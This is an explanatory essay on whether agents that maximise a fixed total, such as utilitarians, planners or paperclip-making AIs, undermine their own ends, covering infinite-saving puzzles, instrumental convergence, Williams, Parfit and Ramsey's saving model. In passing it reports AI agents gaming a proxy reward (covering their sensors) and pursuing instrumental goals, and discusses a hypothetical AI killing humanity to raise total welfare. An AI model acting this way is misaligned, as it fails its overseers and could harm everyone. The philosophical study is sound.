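# Whether Maximising a Fixed Total Leads an Agent to Undermine What It Values

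## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Some agents try to make a total as large as possible. A planner may want to maximise total consumption over all future years, and according to classical utilitarianism, one of the main theories in moral philosophy, people should increase the sum of happiness minus suffering. Such an agent has reason to gather whatever will let it add to the total later, such as savings, resources or power. Philosophers, economists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether the agent could put so much into gathering these that it limits the thing it is trying to maximise.

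### A fund that doubles

An agent holds a fund of 100 units. Whatever it leaves in the fund doubles each period. At any time it can spend some or all of the fund, and each unit spent produces one unit of welfare. The agent wants to maximise total welfare over all periods.

Suppose an agent has 100 units to spend over three periods, and each unit spent buys one unit of welfare. A unit held until period 3 becomes four. The best plan is therefore to spend everything in period 3, for a total of 400. Spending everything in period 1 yields 100, and spending half in period 1 and the rest in period 3 yields 250.

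If there is no last period, every plan that spends anything is worse than some plan that waits longer. When a plan first spends *s* units, another plan can hold those units for one more period and then spend 2*s*, with all other spending unchanged. From then on, the second plan's running total is higher by *s*. An agent that keeps switching to the better plan never spends anything, so its total is zero, which is lower than the total of every plan it passed over.

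Peter Vallentyne describes a version of the puzzle in *Infinity in ethics* (2001), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. At each moment, someone must either produce some value now and none ever after, or wait for a moment when they could produce more. Under a theory that requires people to pick the best option, they must wait every time, so they never produce any value. Landesman's *When to terminate a charitable trust?* (1995) raises the same difficulty about a charity's invested money, since whatever closing date the founders choose, a later one would have helped more people.

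The doubling fund differs from Vallentyne's case in that its owner can spend part of it and keep the rest. An agent that spends half the fund each period uses 50 units, and the other 50 grow back to 100. It can repeat this forever, so its total grows without limit. Even this plan is worse than one that skips the first period's spending and spends an extra 100 units in the next. Both totals are infinite, so comparing the plans requires a rule that Vallentyne also sets out, under which one future is at least as good as another if, from some date on, its running total is never lower. The agent that spends steadily has no best plan either, but it produces welfare in every period, while the agent that always waits produces none.

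How far the puzzle reaches depends on how much less the agent values later welfare. Suppose the agent counts welfare in each period for only a fraction *d* of equal welfare one period earlier, which economists call *discounting*. Waiting one more period multiplies the value of a payment by 2*d*. If *d* is below one half, the best plan is to spend everything at once; if *d* is above one half, waiting is always better. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the economist Koopmans found for a different model of production and saving that zero is the smallest discount rate at which a best path exists, so an agent in that model can count all dates equally and still have a best plan.

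An agent that maximises expected value still waits even if the whole fund has a one-in-ten chance of vanishing each period, because each period of waiting multiplies the expected payout by 1.8. After fifty periods, the expected payout is about 580 trillion units, and the chance that any of the fund remains is about one in two hundred.

### The terms

An agent's *objective* is what it tries to bring about, in a form that lets it rank outcomes, usually by giving each a number. An objective is *aggregate* if that number is the sum of some quantity over people, places or times. Total welfare, the sum of how well all lives go, is an aggregate objective. So is the number of paperclips in the universe, the standard example in AI research. An objective is *fixed* if the agent does not revise it.

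A *maximiser* picks the option with the highest expected value of its objective, which is the average value over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that calling an agent a maximiser makes an assumption about how it chooses but leaves open what it wants. *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the simplest case, a machine that always prefers whichever of two actions it expects to lead to more paperclips.

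An agent wants an *end* for its own sake and a *means* only for what it brings about. AI researchers often call these "terminal goals" and "instrumental goals". *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a robot whose end is to deliver coffee and whose survival is only a means. The robot would step out of the way of a truck without any fear of death, because it couldn't deliver the coffee if it were crushed. But it might let the truck hit it if that were somehow the surest way to get the coffee delivered.

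*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different ends will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and survival. Its best-known statement is in Bostrom (2012), *The Superintelligent Will*. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits that statement into two claims. The first is that certain means would help with a wide range of ends, and the second is that a wide range of agents will pursue those means. Researchers have tried to prove versions of the thesis with several theorems, but Thorstad objects that support for the first claim is often used in place of support for the second. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many of his ends, but he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law.

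That reply is weaker for an agent whose only goal is to maximise one total. Such an agent would keep to its scruples only if breaking them would lower the total. Still, seeking resources is not evidence that an agent is failing to achieve its goal. In the three-period fund, the agent hoards for two periods, which is exactly what its goal requires.

*Undermining* means acting so that the end comes about less than it could have, or never.

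### The case against the worry

There is a short argument that a maximiser cannot undermine its own end. Let V(*a*) be the expected amount of the objective that option *a* would bring about. If some option has a V at least as high as that of every other option, a maximiser picks that option or one that ties with it. If the agent's beliefs are also true, V describes what the world really offers, so no other option was better by the agent's own objective. The agent may still be unlucky, since a gamble with the best odds can fail, but this does not count as undermining its end because it had no better option.

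The argument applies to gathering means. A maximiser compares whole plans, and a plan that gathers means forever without using them scores zero. *Instrumental Rationality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) includes Ryan Millsap's example of the mistake this comparison prevents. Kenny wants to bake a loaf of bread and a cake for a display on Marie Antoinette. Baking a loaf is a means to the display, and baking a giant loaf is a means to baking a loaf, but the giant loaf uses all the flour and leaves none for the cake. Kenny could talk himself into baking the giant loaf if he considered one means-end link at a time, but not if he compared the finished displays.

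The same test applies to power, since an agent will give up any means that it foresees will threaten its end. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans, models a paperclip-making AI that could develop a more powerful system to gather resources for it. Under some designs the AI doesn't develop that system, because it would have the same trouble controlling it that people have controlling AI, and it could lose the resources it needs for paperclips.

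So anyone who expects undermining has to say which part of the argument breaks. There are five candidates.

**The endless fund has no best plan.** Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, note that an agent with finitely many options always has at least one that is as good as any other, while an agent with infinitely many may have none. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* describes the general problem, in which a series of choices, each seemingly justified by plausible principles, converges on a limit worth far less than the values along the way. For the fund, the values along the way are 100, 200, 400 and so on, and the value at the limit is zero. Where no plan is best, every plan brings about less than some other plan would have, so undermining cannot be defined as falling short in that way. Never spending differs from the other plans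 because it brings about less than every plan that spends.

**The agent's beliefs are wrong.** If the agent in the three-period fund believes that a fourth period is coming, it waits through period 3 and loses 400 units of welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more everyday example, in which someone who wants a gin and tonic mixes tonic with petrol, believing that the bottle holds gin. Both agents reason correctly from end to means, but their false beliefs lead them to undermine their ends.

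**The objective is only a proxy.** A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people really value. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The agent still did well by its own objective, and the argument above still holds for it, but the people who wanted the tomatoes watered lost out.

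**Other agents respond.** If the agent merely mispredicts what others will do, its beliefs are wrong and the case is the one above. The case is different when others respond to the objective itself. Suppose an outside investor will add 100 units to the three-period fund in period 1 if he can count on getting 300 back in period 3, and that the repayment produces no welfare that counts towards the objective. With his money the fund would reach 800, leaving 500 for welfare after repayment. But in period 3 a maximiser would spend all 800 on welfare rather than repay him. The investor foresees this and lends nothing, so the maximiser ends with 400, whereas an agent that keeps its promises ends with 500. The maximiser had true beliefs and took the best option available at every step, yet it did worse by its own objective than an agent that also cared about keeping its promises. Philosophers call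 an aim *self-defeating* if agents achieve it less well when they try to achieve it. In this example, the maximiser would do better if it could commit to repayment in advance. Arntzenius and colleagues, writing about endless series of choices, likewise conclude that rational agents should welcome the ability to bind themselves.

**The objective changes.** The argument assumes that the agent who carries out the plan wants what the agent who chose it wanted. According to *Paperclip maximizer*, a machine that can rewrite itself would leave its objective alone, because a machine with a different objective would make fewer paperclips. A change would then have to come from outside or by accident. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun imagines a large population of paperclip-making machines with no central authority. A machine that puts slightly more energy into copying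 itself and slightly less into paperclips leaves more copies. Over many generations, paperclip-making becomes a leftover habit, without any machine deciding to abandon it. Arun offers this as speculation, with no model of how fast the drift would happen or how well error-checking could stop it.

### Four outcomes that look alike

People who worry about maximisers often have different outcomes in mind, and the fund can produce each of them. To get the outcome in which some people lose, suppose that each period is the lifetime of a different generation.

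| Outcome | In the fund | Undermining by the agent's own objective? | Undermining by the standard of the people affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sacrifice pays off later | Nothing for two periods, then 400 | No | No, if they want the same total |
| The end never comes about | The agent waits forever | Yes | Yes |
| The total rises while particular people lose | The first generation gets 0 where it could have had 100; the third gets 400 | No | Yes, if they care who gets the welfare |
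| The agent comes to want the means | The agent reaches period 3 with 400 and keeps it | Yes by its old objective, no by its new one | Yes, if they wanted the welfare |

The sacrifice and the case where particular people lose involve identical amounts, but they differ in whether the people who go without are the people who later receive. Someone who saves through youth and spends in old age benefits from their own sacrifice, whereas a first generation that goes without so that a third can have 400 gets nothing back. This makes no difference to a maximiser of total welfare, because a total doesn't record who gets what. A critic who objects on behalf of the first generation is rejecting the agent's objective, and has not shown that the agent fails to achieve it.

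Wanting the means for their own sake is the hardest case to judge, because the answer depends on whose objective one uses and when it was held. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers had trained to open chests with keys. It also learned the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. If opening chests was ever its only goal, it undermined that goal. If training had made it value keys from the start, it served its own goals and failed only at what the researchers wanted. Thorstad adds that the agent was very simple, and doubts that a system trained broadly on human text would make the same mistake.

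Behaviour over a short stretch does not always distinguish these outcomes. In period 2 of the fund, the agent saving for period 3, the agent that will wait forever and the agent that has come to want the fund for its own sake have all spent nothing. Announcing a last period would separate them. The saver would spend when its date arrived, and the agent that was waiting only because a better date always lay ahead would also spend, but the agent that wants the fund for its own sake would keep it.

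## Thought experiments about agents who maximise total welfare

Philosophers have tested the aim of maximising total welfare mainly by imagining the choices of someone who pursues it and asking whether that person acts well. They usually have in mind act-utilitarianism, the theory that an act is right if no other available act would bring about more total welfare. J. J. C. Smart and Bernard Williams each wrote half of *Utilitarianism* (1973), Smart defending the theory and Williams attacking it.

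In some thought experiments, the total rises while particular people lose their lives or give up what they care about most. In others, people who aim to maximise the total produce a lower total than they would have by aiming at something else. Critics of utilitarianism use both kinds, but only in the second does the agent undermine its own end.

### Killing and replacing a population

Suppose someone could painlessly kill everyone alive and replace them with happier beings. Total welfare would rise, so according to act-utilitarianism this would be right unless another option would raise it further. Knutsson (2019) collects several versions of this case in *The world destruction argument*. In one, the replacements are genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines, and the gain in welfare may be slight. In another, the people killed had been living in a paradise without suffering.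 J. J. C. Smart mentions a cruder version, in which a larger population of contented sheep and pigs replaces most of humanity. He was not worried by it, because he thought nobody who favoured the idea would have the slightest chance of persuading others to adopt it.

If only the total matters, a death matters only because of the welfare it prevents, and a new happy life can fully make up for that loss. Most people think killing someone wrongs that person, however happy the replacement is. If they are right, total welfare is not the only thing that matters.

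Utilitarians can reply that such a plan would almost never be the best available, since it could fail and others would resist it. Knutsson thinks one of the more feasible routes is an advanced AI that kills everyone on Earth and then creates many more sentient beings. Even then, he finds it plausible that building the AI carefully and peacefully would do more for total welfare, because a failure could prevent vast amounts of happiness or cause vast suffering. But he adds that someone might one day be confident enough in such an AI for the killing to have the highest expected value, in which case utilitarianism would still favour it.

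Some utilitarians welcome the replacement itself. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has written that humans should step down if wiser and happier beings could take their place. As Knutsson notes, Tännsjö may have a peaceful and gradual change in mind, in which people die at the usual age and the next generation is of a new kind. The final population could be the same whether the change is gradual or involves killing, so someone who accepts the first and rejects the second may object only to how that population comes about, which a sum of welfare does not measure.

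### Destroying the world to end suffering

R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, used a similar case against the view that people should minimise total suffering. A ruler controls a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. People now alive will inevitably experience some suffering before they all die naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and on this view the ruler has a duty to use it. Smart thought that this would be wicked, and that someone who wants to maximise happiness could explain why, because the weapon would also prevent the happiness those people would otherwise have had.

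Knutsson argues that people who maximise total welfare are no better placed. They count happiness as well as suffering, so they would not simply destroy a happy world, but they would kill everyone in it if the replacements brought a higher total. Suppose that the ruler has three options, with these amounts of happiness and suffering over the whole future:

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Total welfare |
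|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everyone alive | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Kill everyone and replace nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kill everyone and create a larger population | 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 |

A ruler who only wants to minimise suffering kills everyone and creates no one to replace them. A ruler who wants to maximise total welfare also kills everyone, but then creates the larger population, even though it will suffer twice as much as the present one. The people killed lose everything, but the second ruler has not undermined the goal of maximising total welfare, because the total is 1,400 and could have been 700.

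Maximising total welfare can also require destruction without replacement. J. J. C. Smart later wrote that only a pessimist who thinks sentient beings are mostly more miserable than happy could draw that conclusion from classical utilitarianism. Knutsson answers that classical utilitarianism counts the sum over the future, so the conclusion could follow even if everyone alive today were happy. He also thinks that most sentient beings already fare badly. His evidence includes ratings of the welfare of US farm animals by an agricultural economist and an animal welfare expert, on a scale from −10 to 10. They gave caged laying hens −8 and −7, but chickens raised for meat 3 and −8. Since two experts can differ by 11 points about the same chickens, nobody can be sure whether the total for all sentient beings is above or below zero.

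Knutsson argues that replacing everyone is more objectionable than destroying the world to prevent suffering, because killing to prevent harm seems more acceptable than killing to create happiness. He compares killing to prevent harm to putting down a sick animal and to shooting someone who is about to kill others. Neither comparison fits the ruler well, because the animal escapes its own pain and the attacker is the source of the danger, whereas the ruler would kill many happy people who threaten nobody. Knutsson also denies that positive welfare exists, a view few utilitarians would accept. But he needs neither claim for his main conclusion, which is that for both kinds of utilitarian, one can describe a situation in which killing everyone gives the best sum.

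One way to avoid these results is to change what the total counts. *Exit Duty Generator* (Häyry, 2023) revises negative utilitarianism to focus on the frustration of needs, so that it no longer implies a duty to end all sentient life. Another way is to rank populations by something other than total welfare, although Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that every such ranking violates at least one of a short list of plausible conditions.

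### George and Jim

Williams chose less extreme cases than killing everyone. He wanted to show that something is wrong with how utilitarians decide, even when they may reach the right answer.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who has no such objection and will probably advance the research faster than George would.

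Jim is on a botanical expedition when he comes across soldiers in a small South American town. They are about to shoot twenty local people, chosen at random, as a warning to protesters. Their captain offers Jim, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one of the prisoners himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier named Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim has no way of overpowering the soldiers, and the prisoners are begging him to accept.

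Act utilitarianism implies that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams objected that utilitarians find both answers obvious. Utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which Williams called *negative responsibility*. George's opposition to weapons research then counts as one source of satisfaction among everyone else's, and he should set it aside whenever other people's plans mean that acting on it would produce a smaller total. Williams thought that a person who treated the convictions he had built his life around this way would lose his integrity, because his actions would no longer come from those convictions.

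Williams considered two effects that a utilitarian might say the sums leave out, and found both too small to matter. Jim may be haunted by the killing, and George's example may lead others into weapons research. The nineteen lives saved outweigh Jim's distress. His distress is also irrational by utilitarian standards if shooting was the right act, and Williams argued that a consistent utilitarian should give irrational feelings no weight. Otherwise, a majority's disgust at the mere presence of a harmless minority could tip the sum towards removing that minority. Hardly anyone will ever be in a position to follow Jim's example, and George's job is not public enough for many people to copy him.

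The better reply is to defend the calculation. If Jim refuses, the relatives of the dead can rightly tell him that he could have prevented most of the deaths. Williams himself thought that the utilitarian was probably right about Jim, though wrong about George. He objected that the utilitarian's questions alone cannot settle Jim's case, because the difference between killing someone and failing to stop a killer also matters. He did not argue that total welfare falls if Jim shoots or George takes the job. When Jim shoots, nineteen people live who would have died, and when George takes the job, the research goes more slowly and his family has an income.

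### Violating rights to prevent violations

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick gave a reason to think that adding up something other than welfare would lead to similar trouble. He described a "utilitarianism of rights", under which people should minimise the total amount of rights violations. Suppose that a mob will kill five innocent people unless the sheriff punishes someone for a crime, and that he can calm the mob by framing and executing one innocent man. This would violate one person's right to life and prevent five such violations, so a utilitarian about rights would tell him to do it. The case was already a standard objection to ordinary utilitarianism, as Knutsson notes, and counting rights instead of welfare does not avoid it.

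Nozick instead treated rights as limits on what anyone may do, whatever their goals. On this view, the sheriff may not frame the man, even to prevent more violations of the same kind.

A defender of the total can ask why someone who cares about rights would let five violations happen to avoid committing one. The five have the same right to life as the man in the cell. Nozick answered that each person has a separate life, which others may not use for their own ends without consent. That may be a good reason to accept the limit, but the sheriff who frames the man still minimises violations, because one occurs instead of five. If that is his end, refusing would undermine it. Any agent that cares only about a total will make such trades, just as a paperclip maximiser would melt down one paperclip to make two.

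### The paradox of hedonism

Trying to raise a total can lower it if the attempt itself does damage. An old example is the pursuit of one's own happiness. Henry Sidgwick observed in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that people who care too much about getting pleasure tend to get less of it, which he called the paradox of hedonism. Railton (1984) explains the paradox in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. Friendships and commitments are among the greatest sources of happiness, and someone who sees his friends mainly as means to his own happiness may be unable to have the friendships that would make him happiest. He may notice that people who think less about their own happiness are happier than he is.

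Railton mentions that a society might likewise be less happy if happiness were its only goal than if it had a wider range of goals. Williams gave a reason to expect this. People get much of their welfare from carrying out their own projects, such as bringing up a family or supporting a cause. If everyone's only project were to maximise welfare, there would be no other projects for them to help along, and the aim would be empty.

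Both philosophers rely on familiar observations about people rather than measurements, and Railton calls the paradox practical rather than logical. An agent whose happiness did not depend on caring about other things could aim at happiness directly and get it.

Railton solves this by separating the standard for a good choice from the way of making it. A *subjective hedonist* decides what to do by asking what will make him happiest. An *objective hedonist* holds that he should do whatever would in fact make him happiest, even if that means thinking about something else. A *sophisticated hedonist*, in Railton's terms, aims for the happiest life he can have and is prepared to stop thinking about happiness whenever thinking about it gets in the way.

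He compares this person to a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A professional advises the player to devote himself to the game and think less about how he is doing. The player works at this until he enjoys tennis for its own sake, and his results improve. He still wants to win and doesn't have to hide it from himself, since he would have given up the new approach if it had made him play worse. A sophisticated hedonist treats friendship in the same way. He does many things for his friends' sake, but he would change how he lives if he found that it kept him from the happiest life open to him.

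This solution fits the argument that a maximiser cannot undermine its end. If a maximiser can become someone who calculates less, and knows that this would lead to more happiness, it will do so. The hedonist who keeps calculating has either overlooked that option or cannot change.

### A secret morality

Sidgwick asked whether thinking about the greatest good tends to bring it about, and decided that in many areas of life people should not think about it too much. As Williams describes in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Sidgwick thought total welfare would be higher if most people valued honesty, loyalty and their own children for their own sake. But a few enlightened people might be able to tell when an exception would do good. If they announced the exceptions, they might weaken other people's morality more than they improved it. Sidgwick therefore concluded that an act could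 be right if done secretly but wrong if done openly, and that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly quiet too.

Williams called the view "Government House utilitarianism", because it reminded him of colonial officials ruling people who did not share their outlook. A class of theorists would understand why the ordinary moral rules are useful, and everyone else would simply follow them. In his earlier essay, he had explained why the arrangement would depend on ignorance. Blame changes behaviour partly because people think it depends on whether they deserve it. It would have less effect if they found out that officials blamed people whenever doing so was useful. A utilitarian elite would have to manipulate everyone else, and Williams expected that the elite would need coercion or severe political restrictions to stay in place.

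If Williams is right about the coercion, secrecy would lower total welfare, so utilitarians have their own reason to give it up. If instead the elite keeps its secret, makes its exceptions wisely and raises the total, someone can still object that people have a right to know how others govern them. That objection resembles the one on behalf of the sheriff's victim, and it gives a reason to value openness as well as welfare.

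R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century utilitarian, assigned both ways of thinking to the same person. On his account, people mostly follow simple principles learned in childhood and feel great repugnance at breaking them. In calmer moments, they use utilitarian reasoning to judge which principles are worth having. Williams doubted that anyone could keep the two apart. Someone who has spent the afternoon regarding loyalty as a useful device would have to deliberately forget that view, in a sense, to feel loyalty's full force when a friend is in trouble. Railton used the example of a tennis player to suggest that people can sometimes pursue a further goal and remain devoted to the activity itself. But a tennis player rarely has to choose between the game and winning, whereas someone who reflects on loyalty may well find that betraying a friend would do more good.

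### Parfit's two kinds of self-defeat

Derek Parfit gave the standard account of such problems in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called a theory *indirectly self-defeating* if trying to achieve the aims it gives people makes them achieve those aims less well, because of how trying affects their motives and habits of thought, as in the paradox of hedonism. He called a theory *directly self-defeating* if people achieve those aims less well even when each of them successfully follows it.

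The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual example of direct self-defeat. Suppose Ann and Ben each choose, without knowing what the other will do, between taking 1 unit of welfare and giving the other 3 units.

| | Ben gives | Ben takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann gives** | Ann 3, Ben 3 (total 6) | Ann 0, Ben 4 (total 4) |
| **Ann takes** | Ann 4, Ben 0 (total 4) | Ann 1, Ben 1 (total 2) |

If Ann cares only about her own welfare, she gets 1 unit more by taking, whatever Ben does. Ben is in the same position, so they both take and end up with 1 unit each, although they would have had 3 each if both had given. Neither has made a mistake by the standard of self-interest, so self-interest is directly self-defeating for the two of them together.

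The result changes if Ann and Ben both want to maximise total welfare. Giving adds 3 units to the total and taking adds only 1, so both give and the total is 6. Parfit argued that a theory cannot be directly self-defeating for a group if it gives everyone the same aim. Because Ann and Ben have the same aim, neither can succeed at the other's expense.

People who share an aim can still fall short of the best total. Suppose two rescuers can save ten swimmers if both go to the north beach, six if both go to the south beach and nobody if they split up. If each expects the other to go south, they both go south. Neither could have saved more people by going north alone, but they could have saved four more by going north together. To do that, they need to talk or to have agreed on a plan beforehand.

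A maximiser faces a harder problem when it meets people with other aims. Williams imagined a conflict between a utilitarian and a self-interested opponent. The utilitarian will always take the least bad step that will prevent the worst outcome, including striking first. The opponent knows this and escalates, so the utilitarian has to go further. Each step is justified when the utilitarian takes it, but together the steps end in disaster. Williams thought that conflict was less likely to escalate if people had a firm disposition to hold back, even in particular cases where doing so would have very bad results. He gave no model or historical example, so his argument shows that total welfare could fall in this way but not how often it does.

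In Parfit's terms, this is indirect self-defeat. The harm occurs because the opponent knows how the utilitarian makes decisions, as in the case of the investor who would not lend to a maximiser.

### Choosing how to decide

If aiming at total welfare lowers it, then by the utilitarian standard people should aim at something else. Parfit did not think this made the standard wrong. He imagined Satan arranging the world so that believing the true theory of rationality has bad effects by that theory's own standard. This would change what happens to believers but not which theory is true. Parfit called a theory *self-effacing* if, by its own standard, people should believe some other theory.

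Williams thought it reasonable to suppose that total welfare would be highest if few people, or none, accepted utilitarianism. He held that utilitarianism would not be worth the name if it demanded only that the world go as well as possible and left open how anyone should think. He did not settle whether this would make the theory unacceptable or would mean only that nobody should accept it. The objection has some force against a moral theory, since people want a moral theory to help them decide what to do. But an agent whose end is total welfare has no reason to care whether its view counts as utilitarianism. If total welfare rises when the agent stops reasoning as a utilitarian, it gets more of what it wanted.

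It is harder to say whether such an agent is still maximising, because a disposition that is good overall will sometimes lead it to pass over the best act. Ordinary rules of thumb have this effect too. Williams gives the example of a business that lets small errors through because correcting them costs more than the errors do. Suppose a gas company sends out 10,000 bills, 1 in 100 undercharges by £20, and checking a bill costs £1. Checking every bill would cost £10,000 and checking none would lose £2,000, so the company does better to check none, even though it knows about 100 bills will be wrong. J. J. C. Smart accepted such rules, but he insisted that someone who can already see that breaking a rule would do more good should break it. He called refusing to do so "rule worship".

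A person with a deep attachment may see that an exception would increase total welfare and still be unable to make it. Suppose that a mother who loves her child will bring about 1,000 units of welfare over her life, and that a mother who treats everyone's interests alike will bring about 800. One day the loving mother can give 10 units to her child or 50 to some strangers, and she helps her child. The 40 units lost are already accounted for in the 1,000. Her act did not maximise welfare, although becoming a loving mother did. The total would be 1,040 if she could love her child and still help the strangers, but a mother who could set her love aside so easily might not have the kind of love that leads to the 1,000. Parfit called acts like hers "blameless wrongdoing", because she acts wrongly from a motive that she would be wrong to lose.

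Railton keeps a connection between an agent's motives and total welfare. He describes a husband, Juan, who looks after his wife because he loves her. Juan does not work out the effect on total welfare each time he helps her, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible. *The Alienation Objection*, an article in an online textbook on utilitarianism, calls this approach the sophisticated strategy. It also describes another strategy, in which caring directly about a particular person is part of caring about everyone's welfare, so Juan would not need a separate motive.

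Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, reply that Railton mislocates the problem. People distinguish kinds of relationship partly by the conditions under which each would end. If Juan would leave his wife once he could do more good elsewhere, his commitment differs from ordinary love, whatever he thinks about from day to day. If they are right, and people get less from relationships with such a condition, Juan has a utilitarian reason to drop it. Railton accepts the parallel point about hedonism. The happiest lives may belong to people who would knowingly give up some happiness for other things, and in that case a sophisticated hedonist has reason to stop believing in hedonism.

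If Juan drops the condition, he stops being a maximiser, and he won't abandon his new loyalty for the sake of the total even if it begins to do more harm than good. If he keeps the condition, he can correct himself, but he may miss out on what only unconditional love provides. The better choice depends on how much people gain from unconditional love and how often circumstances change. Philosophers have mostly argued about this without measuring either.

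A utilitarian could respond to Knutsson's example of the ruler by saying that a moral person would have trained herself never to consider killing everyone. Knutsson replies that the killing could still be right by the utilitarian standard, whatever she had trained herself to do. The best disposition also varies from person to person, and a president or dictator might do the most good by being prepared to kill everyone if enough welfare were at stake. If utilitarians should ever calculate, they should do so when the stakes are that high. Many political decisions could have stakes of that size if people could one day settle other galaxies, as writers on "astronomical waste" suppose.

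### What intuitions can settle

Reactions to these cases are evidence about what people value. If people understand the ruler's options and still refuse to kill everyone for a total of 1,400, they value something besides the total. They may care about the people already alive, or about not doing the killing themselves. J. J. C. Smart thought that utilitarians had to appeal to their readers' benevolence and that argument might not settle every difference in basic attitudes. He preferred a universe with two million happy beings to one with a million equally happy ones, but did not know how to argue with someone who felt otherwise.

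An agent that values only the total doesn't have the attitudes that make the ruler's choice seem terrible. It has already counted the welfare the victims would have had, so telling it that they died gives it no new reason to change its mind. The paradox of hedonism and Williams's argument about escalating conflict could give it one, because if people and their opponents behave as these philosophers expect, another option would produce a higher total. An agent that accepted this criticism would have a reason to change how it makes decisions, but that reason would come from the total it was already trying to maximise.

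## Models of saving in which enjoyment keeps being put off

Economists have calculated how much a society would save if it wanted to maximise total welfare over all future time. In these models, people give up consumption now only so that they or their descendants can consume more later. In some of the models, early generations make a large sacrifice and later ones enjoy the result. In others, no plan is best, and a planner who kept switching to a better plan would put off the enjoyment forever.

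### Ramsey's problem

In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), Frank Ramsey asked how much of its income a nation should save. He imagined a community that lasts for ever with a constant population. Whatever people don't consume adds to their capital, and more capital means more output later. An extra unit of consumption always adds some welfare, but it adds less the more people already consume. Ramsey wanted the path with the highest total welfare, and he counted later welfare in full because he thought discounting it was "ethically indefensible".

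If the future is endless, total welfare may be infinite. A community that enjoys 5 units of welfare every year has an infinite total, and so does one that enjoys 6, so their totals don't show which is better off. Ramsey avoided this problem by assuming that economic causes alone could never raise enjoyment above some finite rate. He called the highest rate that people could reach or approach "bliss". His planner minimises the sum of each year's shortfall from bliss.

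Suppose bliss is 8 units a year. If welfare in successive years is 4, 6, 7, 7.5 and so on, the shortfalls are 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, which add up to 8. A community that stays at 7 for ever falls short by 1 every year, so its total shortfall is infinite and it does worse. Comparing total shortfalls works only if welfare approaches bliss quickly enough. Shortfalls of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum still grows without limit.

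A community that wants a small shortfall has to save, but not everything, because going without also adds to the shortfall. Ramsey found that the amount saved per year, multiplied by the welfare that an extra pound of spending would bring, should equal the gap between bliss and present welfare. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave him a short proof. If a community that saves £300 a year saves £1 less this year, it will reach every later stage 1/300 of a year late. It therefore exchanges 1/300 of a year of bliss for 1/300 of a year at its present level of welfare. On the best path, the resulting loss equals the gain from spending the extra pound.

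Ramsey applied the rule to a family with £500 a year, using made-up welfare scores in which bliss is 8. If the family spends £200, its welfare is 3, which is 5 short of bliss. Spending an extra pound at that level would add about one sixtieth of a unit. Multiplying the remaining £300 by one sixtieth gives 5, which equals the shortfall, so under the rule the family should save about £300. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

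Later economists found a way to compare paths without a ceiling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) credits Carl Christian von Weizsäcker with the *overtaking criterion*, the same rule about running totals that Vallentyne sets out for endless futures. The criterion can leave two paths unranked. If one path yields 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and another yields 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, and both continue in the same way, the path with the larger running total changes every period, so neither overtakes the other. The criterion also does not guarantee that any path is best.

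### The best saving rate in a simple economy

Along a best path, the planner can't gain by moving a little consumption from one year to the next. A unit that people save this year returns slightly more than a unit next year. But the planner may count next year's welfare for less, and if people are getting richer, an extra unit will do less for them next year than it would now. The return on capital must exactly make up for both. This gives the *Ramsey Rule*:

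δ + σg = μ

Here μ is the yearly return on capital, δ is the rate at which the planner discounts later welfare, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of a further unit by about 2%.

In the simplest economy, capital K always produces output of μK, however much of it there is. If people save a fraction s of their output, they add sμK to their capital each year, so capital grows at the rate sμ. The Ramsey Rule requires consumption to grow at the rate (μ − δ)/σ. On the best path the two rates are equal. If capital grew more slowly than consumption, it would run out, and if it grew faster, people would be saving more than they ever used. Setting sμ equal to (μ − δ)/σ and dividing by μ gives the best saving rate:

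s* = (μ − δ)/(σμ)

If the planner doesn't discount, the proportion that people should save is 1/σ, whatever the return on capital. A higher return makes saving more productive, but it also makes later generations richer, and in this economy the two effects cancel out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates the saving rate for a return of 5% a year, using values of δ and σ that three economists chose for their studies of climate change. The table also shows what each rate would mean for a society that produces 100 units in the first year. If that society saved nothing, it could consume 100 units every year.

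| Values chosen by | δ | σ | Best saving rate | Yearly growth of consumption | Consumption at the start | Years until consumption reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 0 | 1.5 | 67% | 3.3% | 33 | 33 |
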